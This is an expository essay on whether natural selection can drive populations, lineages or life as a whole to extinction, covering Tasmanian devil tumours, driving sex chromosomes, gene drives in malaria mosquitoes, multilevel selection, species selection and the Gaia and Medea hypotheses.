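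Tasmanian devils have so far survived devil facial tumour disease. Billie Lazenby and colleagues (2018) estimated that devil numbers fell by an average of 77% in affected areas, but devils were still present at all nine sites they monitored. Genetic change may be one reason they survived. Brendan Epstein and colleagues (2016) compared DNA from three populations before and after the disease arrived, and found that the same two small regions of the genome had changed in all three within four to six generations. Both regions contain genes linked to cancer or immunity. Females also began to breed younger, so more of them had young before the disease killed them.

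Other evidence that devils and tumours are coming to coexist is weaker. Austin Patton and colleagues (2020) estimated from tumour DNA that each case now leads to only about one new case, which would mean the epidemic has stopped accelerating. Maximilian Stammnitz and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and found no reliable support for this.

The forecast was reasonable given the evidence in 2009. It extended the population's trend as if the population's traits were fixed, which may be why it was wrong. The population has survived for about three decades but could still go extinct, because small, scattered populations remain vulnerable to chance events. A second contagious tumour, with a separate origin, has also appeared since the forecast.

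### Why wild cases are hard to prove

To show that selection destroyed a wild population, biologists would need evidence that a harmful trait spread because its carriers left more offspring than their rivals, and that the population would have survived without the trait. Extinction usually removes both kinds of evidence. Fossils can show that males grew larger organs, as in the ostracods, but not how many offspring each male had. Biologists also rarely have a second population for comparison that differs only in the trait.

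In the yeast experiment, producers alone survived the same severe disturbance that drove the mixed population extinct. Only the change in the population's make-up explains the difference, and someone who only counted cells would have missed it. They would have seen a large, steady population go extinct after the disturbance, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the disturbance was too strong for yeast.

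*Paenibacillus* poisons itself through its inherited metabolism, so a culture can die without any evolutionary change. A biologist who found the dead culture might wrongly assume that a more destructive type had recently taken over.

The studies of devils and rabbits were informative because researchers had samples from different stages of each epidemic and could compare animals or viruses over time. For most populations, nobody collects samples until the decline is obvious, and by then a harmful trait may already have replaced its alternatives. To observe such a trait spreading, biologists would have to sample many healthy populations regularly without knowing which would collapse.

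## Selection at several levels, and how it restrains destructive traits

An ordinary cancer dies with its host, unlike the Tasmanian devils' tumour, which outlived the animal it came from. It begins when a mutation lets a cell keep dividing after its neighbours have stopped. That cell leaves more descendants than they do, and further mutations that speed up division spread for the same reason. The tumour may eventually kill the body that feeds it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares life to a set of nested dolls, with genes inside chromosomes, chromosomes inside cells, cells inside bodies and, in honeybees, bodies inside colonies. A trait that spreads at one level may damage the level above.

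Most bodies nevertheless survive long enough to reproduce, partly because selection among the larger units removes those whose parts ruin them. How well this works depends on how many larger units there are and how separate they stay.

### Chromosomes that cheat

In mammals and many insects, sperm with an X chromosome produce daughters and sperm with a Y produce sons. Hamilton (1967) asked what would happen if a mutation made Y-bearing sperm always reach the egg first. Males with this "driving" Y would have only sons, all of whom would carry it.

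Selection normally corrects a shortage of daughters, but a Y chromosome never passes through a daughter, so genes on it lose nothing when daughters become scarce. If every female has two offspring, a normal male leaves one son per mate and a mutant leaves two. The ratio of mutant to normal males therefore doubles every generation. Starting with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, one of them a mutant, Hamilton's assumptions give these expected numbers:

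| Generation | Females | Males | Males with the driving Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 970 | 1,001 | 3% |
| 8 | 783 | 983 | 20% |
| 10 | 412 | 834 | 51% |
| 12 | 67 | 340 | 80% |
| 14 | 1.4 | 25 | 94% |
| 15 | 0.1 | 3 | 97% |

Hamilton admitted that two offspring per female was a severe assumption. If females had more offspring, extinction would take longer, though the driving Y chromosome would spread just as fast.

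A driving X spreads about a third as fast, partly because an X chromosome spends only a third of its generations in males, where it can bias its own transmission. The population grows at first because it has more females, and collapses only when there are too few males to fertilise them.

Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, reran Hamilton's model with an X chromosome carried by more than half of a male's successful sperm, but not all of them. As in the original, each male can fertilise two females, and each mated female has two offspring. If 75% of a male's successful sperm carry the X, the population comes to have three females for every male. Two of the three mate and produce four young, again three females and one male, so numbers hold steady. So 75% is the threshold above which the X eventually destroys the population.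 The threshold is higher if males can fertilise more females.

Meng and Yamashita also studied *Stellate*, a gene on the X chromosome of fruit flies that can kill Y-bearing sperm. During the first of the two cell divisions that make sperm, the gene's protein tends to collect in the cell with the Y. In the second division, most of the protein goes to one of the two resulting cells, so about half of the Y-bearing sperm escape. On average, 73% of the offspring inherit the X. This is just below the model's threshold, but it doesn't show that *Stellate* evolved to be weak because stronger versions had killed off their populations.

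*A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites examples of such collapses: natural driving chromosomes destroyed laboratory colonies of fruit flies, and a wild fruit-fly population in Washington State crashed after a driving X left it with only females.

Selection on the rest of the genome usually opposes a driver. A mutation on another chromosome that disables a driving Y will spread, because its carriers have daughters while daughters are scarce. Hamilton thought this might explain why Y chromosomes have so few active genes. He calculated that such a mutation would slow the driving Y but never quite stop it. Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014) argue in *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?* that females that mate with several males may also protect a population. Drivers commonly damage sperm, so their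 carriers are likely to do badly when the sperm of several males compete.

### A driver built to destroy a population

Geneticists have built drivers to eliminate the mosquitoes that spread malaria. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known one. This driver encodes an enzyme that cuts DNA at one sequence, in a gene that females need to develop normally. The driver sits inside that gene on one chromosome. In cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the intact gene on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying the driver into it. More than 95% of offspring then inherit the driver, instead of half.

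Males that carry the driver are fertile. Females with one copy are also fertile but have fewer offspring. Females with two copies develop partly male anatomy, cannot feed on blood and lay no eggs. While the driver is rare, few females inherit two copies, so it can spread widely before it does much harm.

The researchers set up two cages, each with 300 normal females, 150 normal males and 150 males with one copy of the driver, which gave the driver a frequency of 12.5%. They started each new generation from 650 randomly chosen eggs. In one cage, every mosquito carried the driver by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the driver stalled at 65 to 70% for several generations, but it reached every mosquito by generation 11, and generation 12 produced no eggs.

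These cages kept the generations separate. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, tested the same driver in much larger cages, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together and could swarm. All four populations with the driver died out after 245 to 311 days, while two without it persisted, so the spread of the driver almost certainly caused the extinctions, although people had designed the driver to do this.

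### How resistance arises

Sometimes a cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, adding or losing a few letters of DNA in the process. The enzyme then no longer recognises the site. If the altered gene still works, females that inherit it stay fertile however common the driver becomes. The altered gene's advantage is greatest when most other females are sterile, so a driver strengthens selection for resistance as it spreads.

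An earlier driver, aimed at a different fertility gene, failed in this way. Hammond, Kyrou and colleagues followed it for 25 generations in two cages (*The creation and selection of mutations resistant to a gene drive*, 2017). Its frequency peaked around generation 6 and had fallen below 20% by the end. In one cage, the most common resistance mutation had arisen independently at least ten times.

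Kyrou and colleagues found no working resistance mutation in their cages, but warned that one might appear in a larger population. Morianou, Phillimore and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering resilient gene drives for sustainable malaria control*, have since found such mutations by producing thousands of mutations at the driver's target site. One single-letter change blocked the driver completely. When the researchers put it into cages with the driver, it rose within eight generations to 74–87% of the gene copies that lacked the driver, and the driver then declined. A second change blocked the driver only partly. The driver spread through nearly the whole population but reduced the population's reproduction by only about 40%.

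They estimate that a driver with one target is at least 95% likely to avoid resistance only in populations of up to about 600 mosquitoes, roughly the number in the small cages. Estimates for wild populations range from 1 million to 200 million. Resistance is a form of evolutionary rescue, which is more likely in large populations.

A driver that cuts at several sites is harder to resist, because a single intact target lets it copy itself over any resistance at the others. Morianou and colleagues calculate that two targets would be enough for a population of 36 million, and three for one of 520 billion. These figures assume that resistance is equally likely at every site and that the wild population starts with none.

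Mating habits can also change in response. A male with a driving Y has no daughters, so any female that mates with her brother has a mate with a normal Y. *Gene-drive-mediated extinction is thwarted by population structure and evolution of sib mating* (Bull, Remien and Krone, 2019) shows in models that genes for mating with siblings spread easily once a destructive driver is present. The drawback for the population is that inbred broods are usually smaller.

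### How a trait can lose in every group and still spread

Resistance works against a driver within a single population. Selection among groups can also work against a harmful trait, even if the trait has the advantage inside every group.

Suppose a group contains a share *p* of cooperators. Everyone in it leaves 1 + 4*p* offspring, except that cooperators leave 0.5 fewer because cooperating is costly. Two groups of 100 then fare like this:

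| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.7 | 1.3 | |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 4.2 | 1.8 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 296 of 380 | 26 of 170 | 322 of 550 |
| New share of cooperators | 78% | 15% | 59% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group, but their overall share rises from 50% to 59% because the group with more cooperators produces more than twice as many offspring as the other.

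The population geneticist George Price found an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two effects. For groups that start at equal size, it reads

*W̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W* Δ*p*)

Here *W* is a group's average number of offspring per member, and Δ*p* is the change in its share of cooperators. *W̄* and Δ*p̄* are the same figures for the whole population. The first term, the covariance (Cov), measures the extent to which groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The second is the average change inside groups, weighted by how many offspring each group leaves. In the example, the first term is 0.315 and the second is −0.08. Dividing their sum, 0.235, by the population average of 2.75 offspring gives a rise of 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points, in the share of cooperators.

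The rise doesn't last if the groups stay apart. Group A soon makes up nearly the whole population, and cooperators are a shrinking share of Group A. Their overall share peaks at about 69% after three or four generations, then falls to 48% by the tenth and 4% by the twentieth.

Regrouping can keep the process going, but only if the new groups differ from one another. If the offspring mixed completely and formed two groups with 59% cooperators each, the covariance would be zero and the share would fall to 55% in the next generation. In this example, cooperators gain whenever more than an eighth of the variation in the population lies between groups, because a cooperator gives up 0.5 units of fitness to provide a total benefit of 4. At the start, 36% of the variation lies between the groups.

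Chance alone produces some variation between groups. If *n* random individuals start each group, the share of variation between groups averages 1/*n*, so cooperators gain in groups of up to seven founders. But in groups that small, a cooperator gets back more than 0.5 from its own contribution, so it isn't making a sacrifice. In larger groups, cooperators gain only if the founders resemble one another more than random individuals would, usually because they are kin. Among full siblings, about half of the inherited variation lies between families.

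In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) modelled groups of full and half siblings in which competition harms the group. Closer kinship strengthened selection among groups against fierce competitors. It also favoured policing, in which individuals reduce their own fitness to suppress competition. But when competition and policing could affect each other's evolution, groups of less closely related individuals sometimes evolved more policing, because they had more competition to suppress.

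Price's equation is an accounting method that holds for any population, so it cannot show that selection among groups is usually the stronger force. Biologists can often describe the same change in terms of help between relatives. Competition within groups can also favor traits that harm the group. Researchers had explained aggression levels in social spider colonies as an adaptation of the colony. *Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies* (Biernaskie and Foster, 2016) found that including competition within colonies gave a much better fit to the data. Its analysis suggests that aggression mainly helps individual spiders secure resources, even though it makes the colony less efficient at foraging or more likely to die out.

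### How larger units gained control of their parts

In a few cases, groups became so integrated that they now reproduce as single units. Biologists call these changes major evolutionary transitions. Genes combined into chromosomes, two free-living microbes merged into the complex cell from which plants and animals descend, single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Each transition brought together parts that could gain by competing with one another.

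Animals limit this competition by starting life as a single cell. Because all of a body's cells descend from that one cell, nearly all inherited variation lies between bodies. A mutant cell can exploit its neighbours for one lifetime, but a body that grows from that mutant has no normal cells to exploit. Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will make eggs and sperm, so a mutation that makes a liver cell multiply never reaches the next generation.

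*Multicellularity in animals* points out that selection among bodies can favour tumour-suppressor genes, which protect a body from selection among its cells. It also cites experiments on *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba whose cells gather when food runs out. Some cells form a stalk and die, while others become spores. When researchers made selection act only within groups, cheats spread, contributing little to the stalk. In nature, selection among groups removes such cheats.

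Each chromosome of a pair normally has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. This fair inheritance restrains destructive genes, because a gene can then become more common only by helping its carriers or their relatives to reproduce. Drivers break this rule, and when they do harm, selection favors genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress them. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, because thousands of genes would benefit from suppressing one that harms them all.

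Honeybee colonies rely on workers to police each other's reproduction. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. Because a queen mates with many males, most workers in a hive are half-sisters, so a worker shares more genes with the queen's sons than with other workers' sons. Policing can fail, as it does in the Cape honeybee.

Ronn's *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* lists a cheat and a restraint for each transition. In the earliest examples, the cheats are short RNA molecules and the restraint is the membranes that kept them apart from longer ones. In the latest, the cheats are selfish individuals and the restraint is the evolution of insect colonies. The pairings for the earliest transitions are partly conjecture. The list includes only transitions that succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate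 how many others failed.

Selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it requires groups that already do. Rainey suggests that the environment sometimes caused groups to reproduce. He imagines bacteria that form mats around separate reeds in a pond. When a mat dies, a cell from another mat may drift over and start a new one that resembles the parent mat. The mats then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, though nothing in the bacteria evolved for that purpose. Rainey thinks AI systems and people could undergo a similar transition together.

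An experiment he describes imposed these conditions on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put an equal mixture into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the wells and started two new ones from small samples of each survivor. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains persisted. Selection among groups can thus overcome a growth advantage within them, at least when half of the groups are discarded every two days.

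### Selection among species

Selection can also act on whole species, because some die out sooner or split into new species more often than others. Hamilton presumed that an outbreeding species could not last long if its Y chromosome was prone to mutate into a driver. If he was right, such mutations tend to be unlikely or easily suppressed in the species alive today.

Rankin, López-Sepulcre, Foster and Kokko (2007) modelled this kind of filter in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*. In their model, two species compete for the same resources. Within each species, selection favours selfish behaviour, such as fighting over nest sites, until further selfishness no longer benefits the individual. The species whose members gain more from selfishness devotes less to reproduction, so its competitor can displace it, even if it could have survived on its own.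 When the researchers simulated many species, those that remained were much less selfish on average.

The same thing happens among colonies in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*. Completely selfish individuals can survive there in isolation, but altruistic colonies grow denser, crowd their selfish neighbours and often drive them extinct.

Selection among species leaves more of the species in which competition does less damage, without making individuals any less competitive. It keeps species prone to ruin uncommon but never eliminates them, because new ones keep arising. Suppose that prone species have an extra 4% risk of extinction every million years, and that 0.5% of the others become prone in the same time. If both kinds split into new species equally often, the prone share settles at 0.5/4, or one species in eight.

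### Plant lineages that may be dead ends

Self-fertilising plants are a possible real case, because a gene for self-fertilisation can have a large immediate advantage. An ordinary plant passes on one set of its genes through each of its own seeds and, on average, another through pollen that fertilises other plants' seeds. A self-fertilising plant passes on two sets through each of its own seeds and may still pass on a third through pollen. The gene therefore spreads unless inbreeding makes the plant's offspring much weaker. But self-fertilising lineages mix their genes less, so in the long run they may adapt more slowly and accumulate more harmful mutations. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins argued in the 1950s that they are evolutionary dead ends.

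Asexual lineages face similar problems. Many dandelions make seeds without fertilisation but have close sexual relatives, and most asexual plants likewise sit on short, recent branches of the evolutionary tree. We would expect this pattern if asexual lineages often arise and soon die out. But we would also expect it if asexuality had arisen only recently on many branches, so the shape of the tree is weak evidence by itself.

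*Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility* (Goldberg et al., 2010) estimated how fast lineages form new species and die out in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes. Many of these plants reject their own pollen. Lineages have often lost this ability and seem almost never to regain it, so it should eventually vanish unless something offsets the losses. The study estimated that self-fertile lineages form new species faster than the others but die out at an even higher rate. Species that reject their own pollen therefore multiply more in the long run, even though individual selection keeps producing self-fertile ones.

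The extinction rates in this study come from a tree of living species, and biologists dispute whether extinction rates can be estimated from such trees. Rabosky and Goldberg (2015), in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation*, showed that the method often links speciation to a trait that has no effect on it, because some branches diversify faster for unrelated reasons. Louca and Pennell (2020) raised a deeper problem in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories* by proving that infinitely many combinations of speciation and extinction rates over time fit the same tree equally well.

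Newer methods allow for unmeasured causes of diversification. Freyman and Höhna (2019) used one on the evening primrose family and found that lineages that became self-fertile first produced new species rapidly, then after several million years began losing species faster than they gained them. But Johnson and colleagues (2011) had found that evening primrose lineages that had lost the genetic mixing of normal sex diversified faster than their sexual relatives. They used the older approach, so Rabosky and Goldberg's criticism applies to their study too.

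Self-fertile lineages are probably shorter-lived in some plant families, but nobody has shown this for plants in general. Fossils avoid part of the problem because they include species that died out. Among the ostracods, extinction rates were far higher in species whose males invested most in mating, which is better evidence that selection among species removes some harmful traits.

### Why the filter needs many separate units

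If there is only one group, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, so nothing offsets the losses of cooperators inside it. Having many groups doesn't help either if a destructive trait can spread between them faster than healthy groups can replace the ruined ones.

Bull and colleagues modelled this as a landscape of patches that are empty, healthy or infected with a destructive driver. Infected patches die out quickly, and migrants from healthy patches are better at recolonising the empty ground. With example rates filled in, 80 of 100 patches would be healthy if there were no driver. Once the driver is present, the number depends on how readily it invades healthy patches:

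| Rate at which the driver invades | Healthy patches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38 |
| 20 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 0.25 |

In the equations, some healthy patches always remain. At the highest rate, they make up about 0.25% of the total, which is 25 patches in a landscape of 10,000 but only a quarter of a patch in a landscape of 100. In the smaller landscape, the last healthy patch would soon disappear, and the infected ones would then die out.

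Selection among units also takes time. Selection among plant lineages works over millions of years, whereas a driver can destroy a mosquito population within a year. Selection among units cannot work at all on a unit that has no rivals or replacements, such as the only known planet with life. In the large-cage experiment, two of the six mosquito populations survived because no carrier of the driver could reach them. If all six had shared one cage, the driver could have spread to every mosquito, leaving no untouched population to replace the one it destroyed.

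## Whether life as a whole undermines the conditions it needs

All life on Earth shares one atmosphere and one connected ocean. Two opposed hypotheses describe how life affects them. According to the Gaia hypothesis, life helps keep the planet habitable, while according to the Medea hypothesis, it tends to destroy the conditions it needs. The names come from Greek myth, in which Gaia is Mother Earth and Medea kills her own children.

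### Gaia

Lovelock and Margulis (1974) pointed out in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* that oxygen and methane react with each other and that a methane molecule lasts only about seven years, so both gases can be present in the air only because organisms keep replacing them. Without life, they argued, the Earth's atmosphere would be mostly carbon dioxide, like those of Mars and Venus.

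The Sun's output has risen by at least 30% since life began, yet they read the geological record as showing that the oceans never froze and the average temperature never exceeded 50°C. They proposed that life had "acquired control of the planetary environment" early on. They thought some system had to detect unfavourable changes and counteract them, and that it was not enough for organisms to produce a warming gas blindly.

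The chemistry shows that life alters the atmosphere, but not that life regulates it, and the 1974 paper deliberately left the mechanism open. That paper described conditions on Earth as those most favourable for life, whereas Lovelock (1989), in *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia*, claimed only that they stay "tolerable". The weaker claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because conditions must be tolerable on any planet that still has life.

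### Medea

The palaeontologist Peter Ward took the opposite view in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009). He argued that life's capacity to evolve, which many people see as the reason for its success, is also the source of its "suicidalness". Harter (2009), in *Book review*, gives Ward's formal claim that life's overall effect has been, and will be, to shorten how long the Earth stays habitable.

Ward thought this followed from Darwin's theory. Korthof (2009) sets out the reasoning in *The Medea Hypothesis*, a review of Ward's book. Populations grow faster than their food supply, so they deplete it and their members compete for what is left. Korthof accepts this but points out that predators have not eaten all their prey, so self-destruction does not follow from competition alone. The consumer model described earlier supports this objection, since its consumers never exhausted their resource.

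### How a planet without rivals could become stable

The standard objection to Gaia, made by the biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins in the early 1980s, is that natural selection cannot have produced planetary regulation. Planets don't reproduce, and the Earth has no rivals. An organism that used resources to stabilise the climate would also be outcompeted by neighbours that benefited from the same climate without contributing.

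Andrew Watson and Lovelock replied in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model planet with dark and pale daisies. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, so they spread when the planet is cold, which warms it. Pale daisies reflect sunlight and spread when the planet is hot, which cools it. The daisies stabilise the temperature, although each type benefits only itself. But this works only because the colour that helps a daisy grow also moves the planet's temperature back toward a habitable level. If plants that thrived in the cold also cooled the planet, selection would push it toward freezing.

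Other replies do not require planets to reproduce. Doolittle returned to the question in 2014 and suggested that survival alone could act as a kind of selection. If some living planets last longer than others, the ones still alive after billions of years will mostly have features that helped them last. Such selection does not meet Lewontin's conditions, because no planet leaves copies of itself. It also cannot make any particular planet more stable.

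Richard Betts and Timothy Lenton proposed a process that works on a single planet. A new form of life that destabilises the environment eventually causes a crash that removes it, and life starts again from the survivors. These resets stop when a stable arrangement happens to arise. If nine arrangements in ten last 10 million years and the tenth lasts a billion, the planet spends 92% of its time in a stable arrangement, even though only one in ten is stable.

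Lenton and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas at different scales. Ordinary natural selection can explain why organisms recycle nutrients locally, because those that recycle share the benefit. At the scale of the planet, an organism's effects spread too far from it for this to work, so Lenton and colleagues used resets and survival as the explanation there.

In *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, Arthur and Nicholson (2023) reduced the proposals to dice games in which the number rolled is the number of steps until the next roll. A ten-sided die averages 5.5 per roll, but the average number showing at a random moment is 7. The die is no better than before, but high numbers stay showing for longer. They conclude that survival alone and simple resets are both sampling effects.

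They then added memory by letting the die gain a face every time it shows its highest number. With this change, their formula gives an average of about 12 after 1,000 steps and 121 after a million. The extra faces represent species that survive a crash in small numbers and give the next ecosystem more to build on. Memory produces real improvement, but the game assumes that the die never loses a face and that no roll ends the game.

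*What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2024) uses a model that allows total extinction. Species affect one another and their environment in random ways, and a sudden shock reduces the number of organisms the planet can support. Some biospheres die out, but those that survive in refuges end up, on average, larger and more stable than biospheres that never had the shock. That average excludes the biospheres that died out. If a shock destroyed 30% of biospheres and made the rest 20% larger, the average size of all of them, counting the extinct ones as zero, would fall by 16%.

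### The Great Oxidation

A geological catastrophe supports the Medea hypothesis only if life caused it and it damaged life as a whole rather than only some organisms. Ward, as quoted by the University of Washington, counts 15 mass extinctions and attributes only one to an impact from space. The university's account attributes the others to the Earth's own processes, but these include volcanoes, which life does not cause.

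Life's role is clearest in the Great Oxidation, about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria had evolved a form of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. Geologists are confident that oxygen rose then, because older rocks contain a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen. They are less sure why it rose when it did, since cyanobacteria may be much older. Volcanoes may have begun to emit less of the gases that consume oxygen, or enough hydrogen may have escaped to space for oxygen to build up.

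Oxygen was poisonous to many existing microbes. Lovelock and Margulis themselves called it a "catastrophic air pollutant" that must have destroyed a vast range of species. But microbes leave few identifiable fossils, so nobody has counted the losses, and Korthof rightly asks for proof of their extent.

The cyanobacteria survived, as did microbes that tolerated oxygen or lived in mud it could not reach. Organisms that used oxygen could get far more energy from their food, which later made animals possible. The *Paenibacillus* cultures died from their own waste, whereas the cyanobacteria's waste mainly harmed other organisms.

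### The snowball glaciations

The rise in oxygen may also have caused a global freeze by destroying methane, which had kept the planet warm under a fainter Sun. Two later glaciations, between about 720 and 635 million years ago, are better documented. The deposits that glaciers left near the equator are strong evidence of extreme cold.

The evidence that life caused the cold is weaker. Ronn attributes the later glaciations to more complex algae, which may have removed carbon dioxide from the air. But shortly before the first of these glaciations, large volcanic eruptions covered land near the equator with fresh basalt, which absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers. Volcanoes may also have released less carbon dioxide. Korthof adds that the Sun was dimmer, so microbes cannot have been the only cause.

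These glaciations contradict the 1974 claim that the oceans never froze. They may also be the closest surface life has come to extinction. Photosynthetic algae still survived, perhaps in open water near the equator, in narrow seas, around hot springs or in meltwater pools where dust had darkened the ice. Whatever caused the glaciations, they eventually ended for geological reasons, because volcanoes kept adding carbon dioxide to the air while frozen rock absorbed little of it.

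### The Late Devonian extinctions

Between about 375 and 360 million years ago, several waves of extinction destroyed most of the world's reefs and many groups of fish. Deep-rooted trees had recently spread across the land. Their roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae then multiplied, and their decay may have used up the oxygen in the water.

Black, carbon-rich rocks from this period show that parts of the sea lost their oxygen. The link to trees rests mainly on timing, but forests spread gradually while the extinctions came in pulses. Volcanic eruptions and rapid cooling are rival explanations, though trees may have made the seas more vulnerable to either.

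If trees were responsible, they suffered little of the damage themselves, and the forests survived. A deep-rooted tree gains water and nutrients while the damage occurs far out at sea, so selection on trees does nothing to limit that damage. According to Arthur and colleagues, land plants also helped to stabilise oxygen afterwards, because more oxygen means more fires, which reduce the plant growth that produces oxygen.

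### The end-Permian extinction

The largest known extinction, about 252 million years ago, killed most marine species. Daniel Rothman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the microbe *Methanosarcina* helped cause it. *Methanosarcina* had acquired genes from another microbe that let it efficiently turn acetate, a common product of decay, into methane. It could then have multiplied on organic matter in the sea floor and released huge amounts of methane, which would have warmed the climate and used up oxygen.

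They offered three pieces of evidence. Carbon isotopes suggested that the disturbance grew faster than exponentially, which they thought fitted a biological explosion better than an eruption. Genetic comparisons dated the gene transfer to a time consistent with the extinction, give or take tens of millions of years. Sediments also became richer in nickel, which the microbe needs to make methane.

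The nickel probably came from enormous eruptions in Siberia, so even this hypothesis requires volcanoes. Most researchers regard the eruptions themselves as the main cause of the extinction. They began shortly before it and heated coal and other carbon-rich rock, which would have released enough gas to warm and acidify the oceans without any new microbe.

Bacteria play a different role in Ward's own account. In a warm sea with little oxygen, some bacteria produce hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous to most animals and plants. Life then worsens a crisis that volcanoes started. Arthur and colleagues accept that this often happens in mass extinctions, and note that diversity took tens of millions of years to return to its earlier peak.

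Life survived each of these events, but nobody could have observed a case in which it didn't. Only the Great Oxidation has an undisputed biological source, and nobody has measured how much it harmed life as a whole. The snowball glaciations threatened nearly all life, but life's role in causing them is uncertain. These cases are good evidence that successful organisms can do enormous damage to others, but much weaker evidence that life tends to eliminate itself.

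### Whether a lifeless Earth would last longer

Ward proposed a more general measure, the total mass of living things. He argued that it has declined over the Earth's history, partly because the first animals destroyed most of the microbial mats that had covered shallow sea floors. Arthur and colleagues cite studies suggesting instead that marine life has become more abundant and that plants added greatly to the total when they colonised the land. Plants now contain about 80% of the carbon in living things, so the forests Ward blames for past disasters make up much of the mass he wants to measure. Estimates for earlier periods are too indirect to establish whether the total has declined.

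Ward also predicted how life will end. As the Sun grows brighter, rocks weather faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, and plant roots speed this up. Ward says that no plant can live below about 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and that oxygen would fall to 1% of the atmosphere within 20 million years of the last plants dying. Korthof estimates that photosynthesis will become impossible in 500 to 800 million years, but wants better evidence that life is the cause.

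Removing carbon dioxide also cools the planet, so plants may bring starvation closer while delaying fatal heat. Harter similarly objects that the Earth might have overheated long ago if life had not removed greenhouse gases from the air. Ward's claim therefore depends on a comparison with an Earth that never had life.

Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues made such a comparison in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026). Their model simulates the core, mantle, crust and climate of a lifeless Earth from an age of 50 million years to 5 billion. At 4.5 billion years, it matches 19 measurements of the pre-industrial Earth, including surface temperature and carbon dioxide level. They conclude that a planet may not need life to stay habitable for billions of years.

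This counts against the strong form of Gaia, in which a planet soon becomes uninhabitable without life. It doesn't support Medea either, since the lifeless planet is about as warm today as the living one was. But the researchers fitted the model to measurements from a planet with life, so its settings may include some of life's effects. They did not check it against conditions on the early Earth. The model also ends only half a billion years from now, around the earliest date plants might run out of carbon dioxide.

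### Luck and feedback on 100,000 planets

A planet can also stay habitable by luck. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, simulated 100,000 imaginary planets to see how much luck matters. Each had a single property, its surface temperature *T*, which changed according to

d*T*/d*t* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

Here *f*(*T*) is the rate at which the planet's feedbacks warm or cool it at each temperature, and *φ* sets a slow trend, such as the effect of a brightening star. Tyrrell chose both at random for each planet, with no bias toward stability. A planet failed if its temperature left the range from −10 to 60°C within 3 billion years.

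He ran every planet 100 times, each time with a new starting temperature and new shocks representing events such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. A full run averaged about 12,000 shocks of around 2°C, 220 of around 8°C, and two or three of around 32°C.

Only 1.45% of all runs succeeded. The table compares the results with what the same success rate would produce if only luck or only feedback mattered:

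| | Luck alone | Simulation | Feedback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets that stayed habitable at least once | 77% | 8.7% | 1.45% |
| Planets that stayed habitable every time | None | 1 in 100,000 | 1.45% |
| Chance that a successful planet succeeds again | 1.45% | 39% | 100% |

A planet that had succeeded once was 27 times as likely as an average planet to succeed in another run, so its feedbacks helped, but it was still more likely to fail than succeed. If the Earth resembles these planets, it had both useful feedbacks and good luck.

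In an Eos article, the Earth scientist David Waltham said that Tyrrell had built luck and stability into the model and then found that neither could explain the results alone. Waltham thought this might seem circular, and said that Daisyworld has the same problem. Tyrrell's answer is that 37 variants of the model, with different feedbacks, shocks and temperature limits, all gave results between the extremes of luck alone and stability alone. But these variants still include both luck and stability, and their success rates differ greatly, so the 39% is not an estimate for real planets.

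The simulation also cannot be used to distinguish between the Gaia and Medea hypotheses, because Tyrrell combined the effects of life and geology in *f*(*T*). A success could have come from organisms that stabilised the climate or from geological processes that stabilised it despite the organisms' effects.

### The Gaian bottleneck

Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver (2016) suggested that life's influence matters most when a planet is young. Life seems to have appeared on Earth soon after conditions allowed it, which suggests it may start easily, yet astronomers have found none elsewhere. Chopra and Lineweaver proposed that young planets tend to overheat or freeze quickly, and that life usually dies out because it doesn't evolve ways to stabilise the climate in time. They called this the Gaian bottleneck.

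In this scenario, most life dies out early because it fails to stop its planet from becoming uninhabitable, a change it did not cause. A universe full of extinct biospheres would therefore not by itself support the Medea hypothesis.

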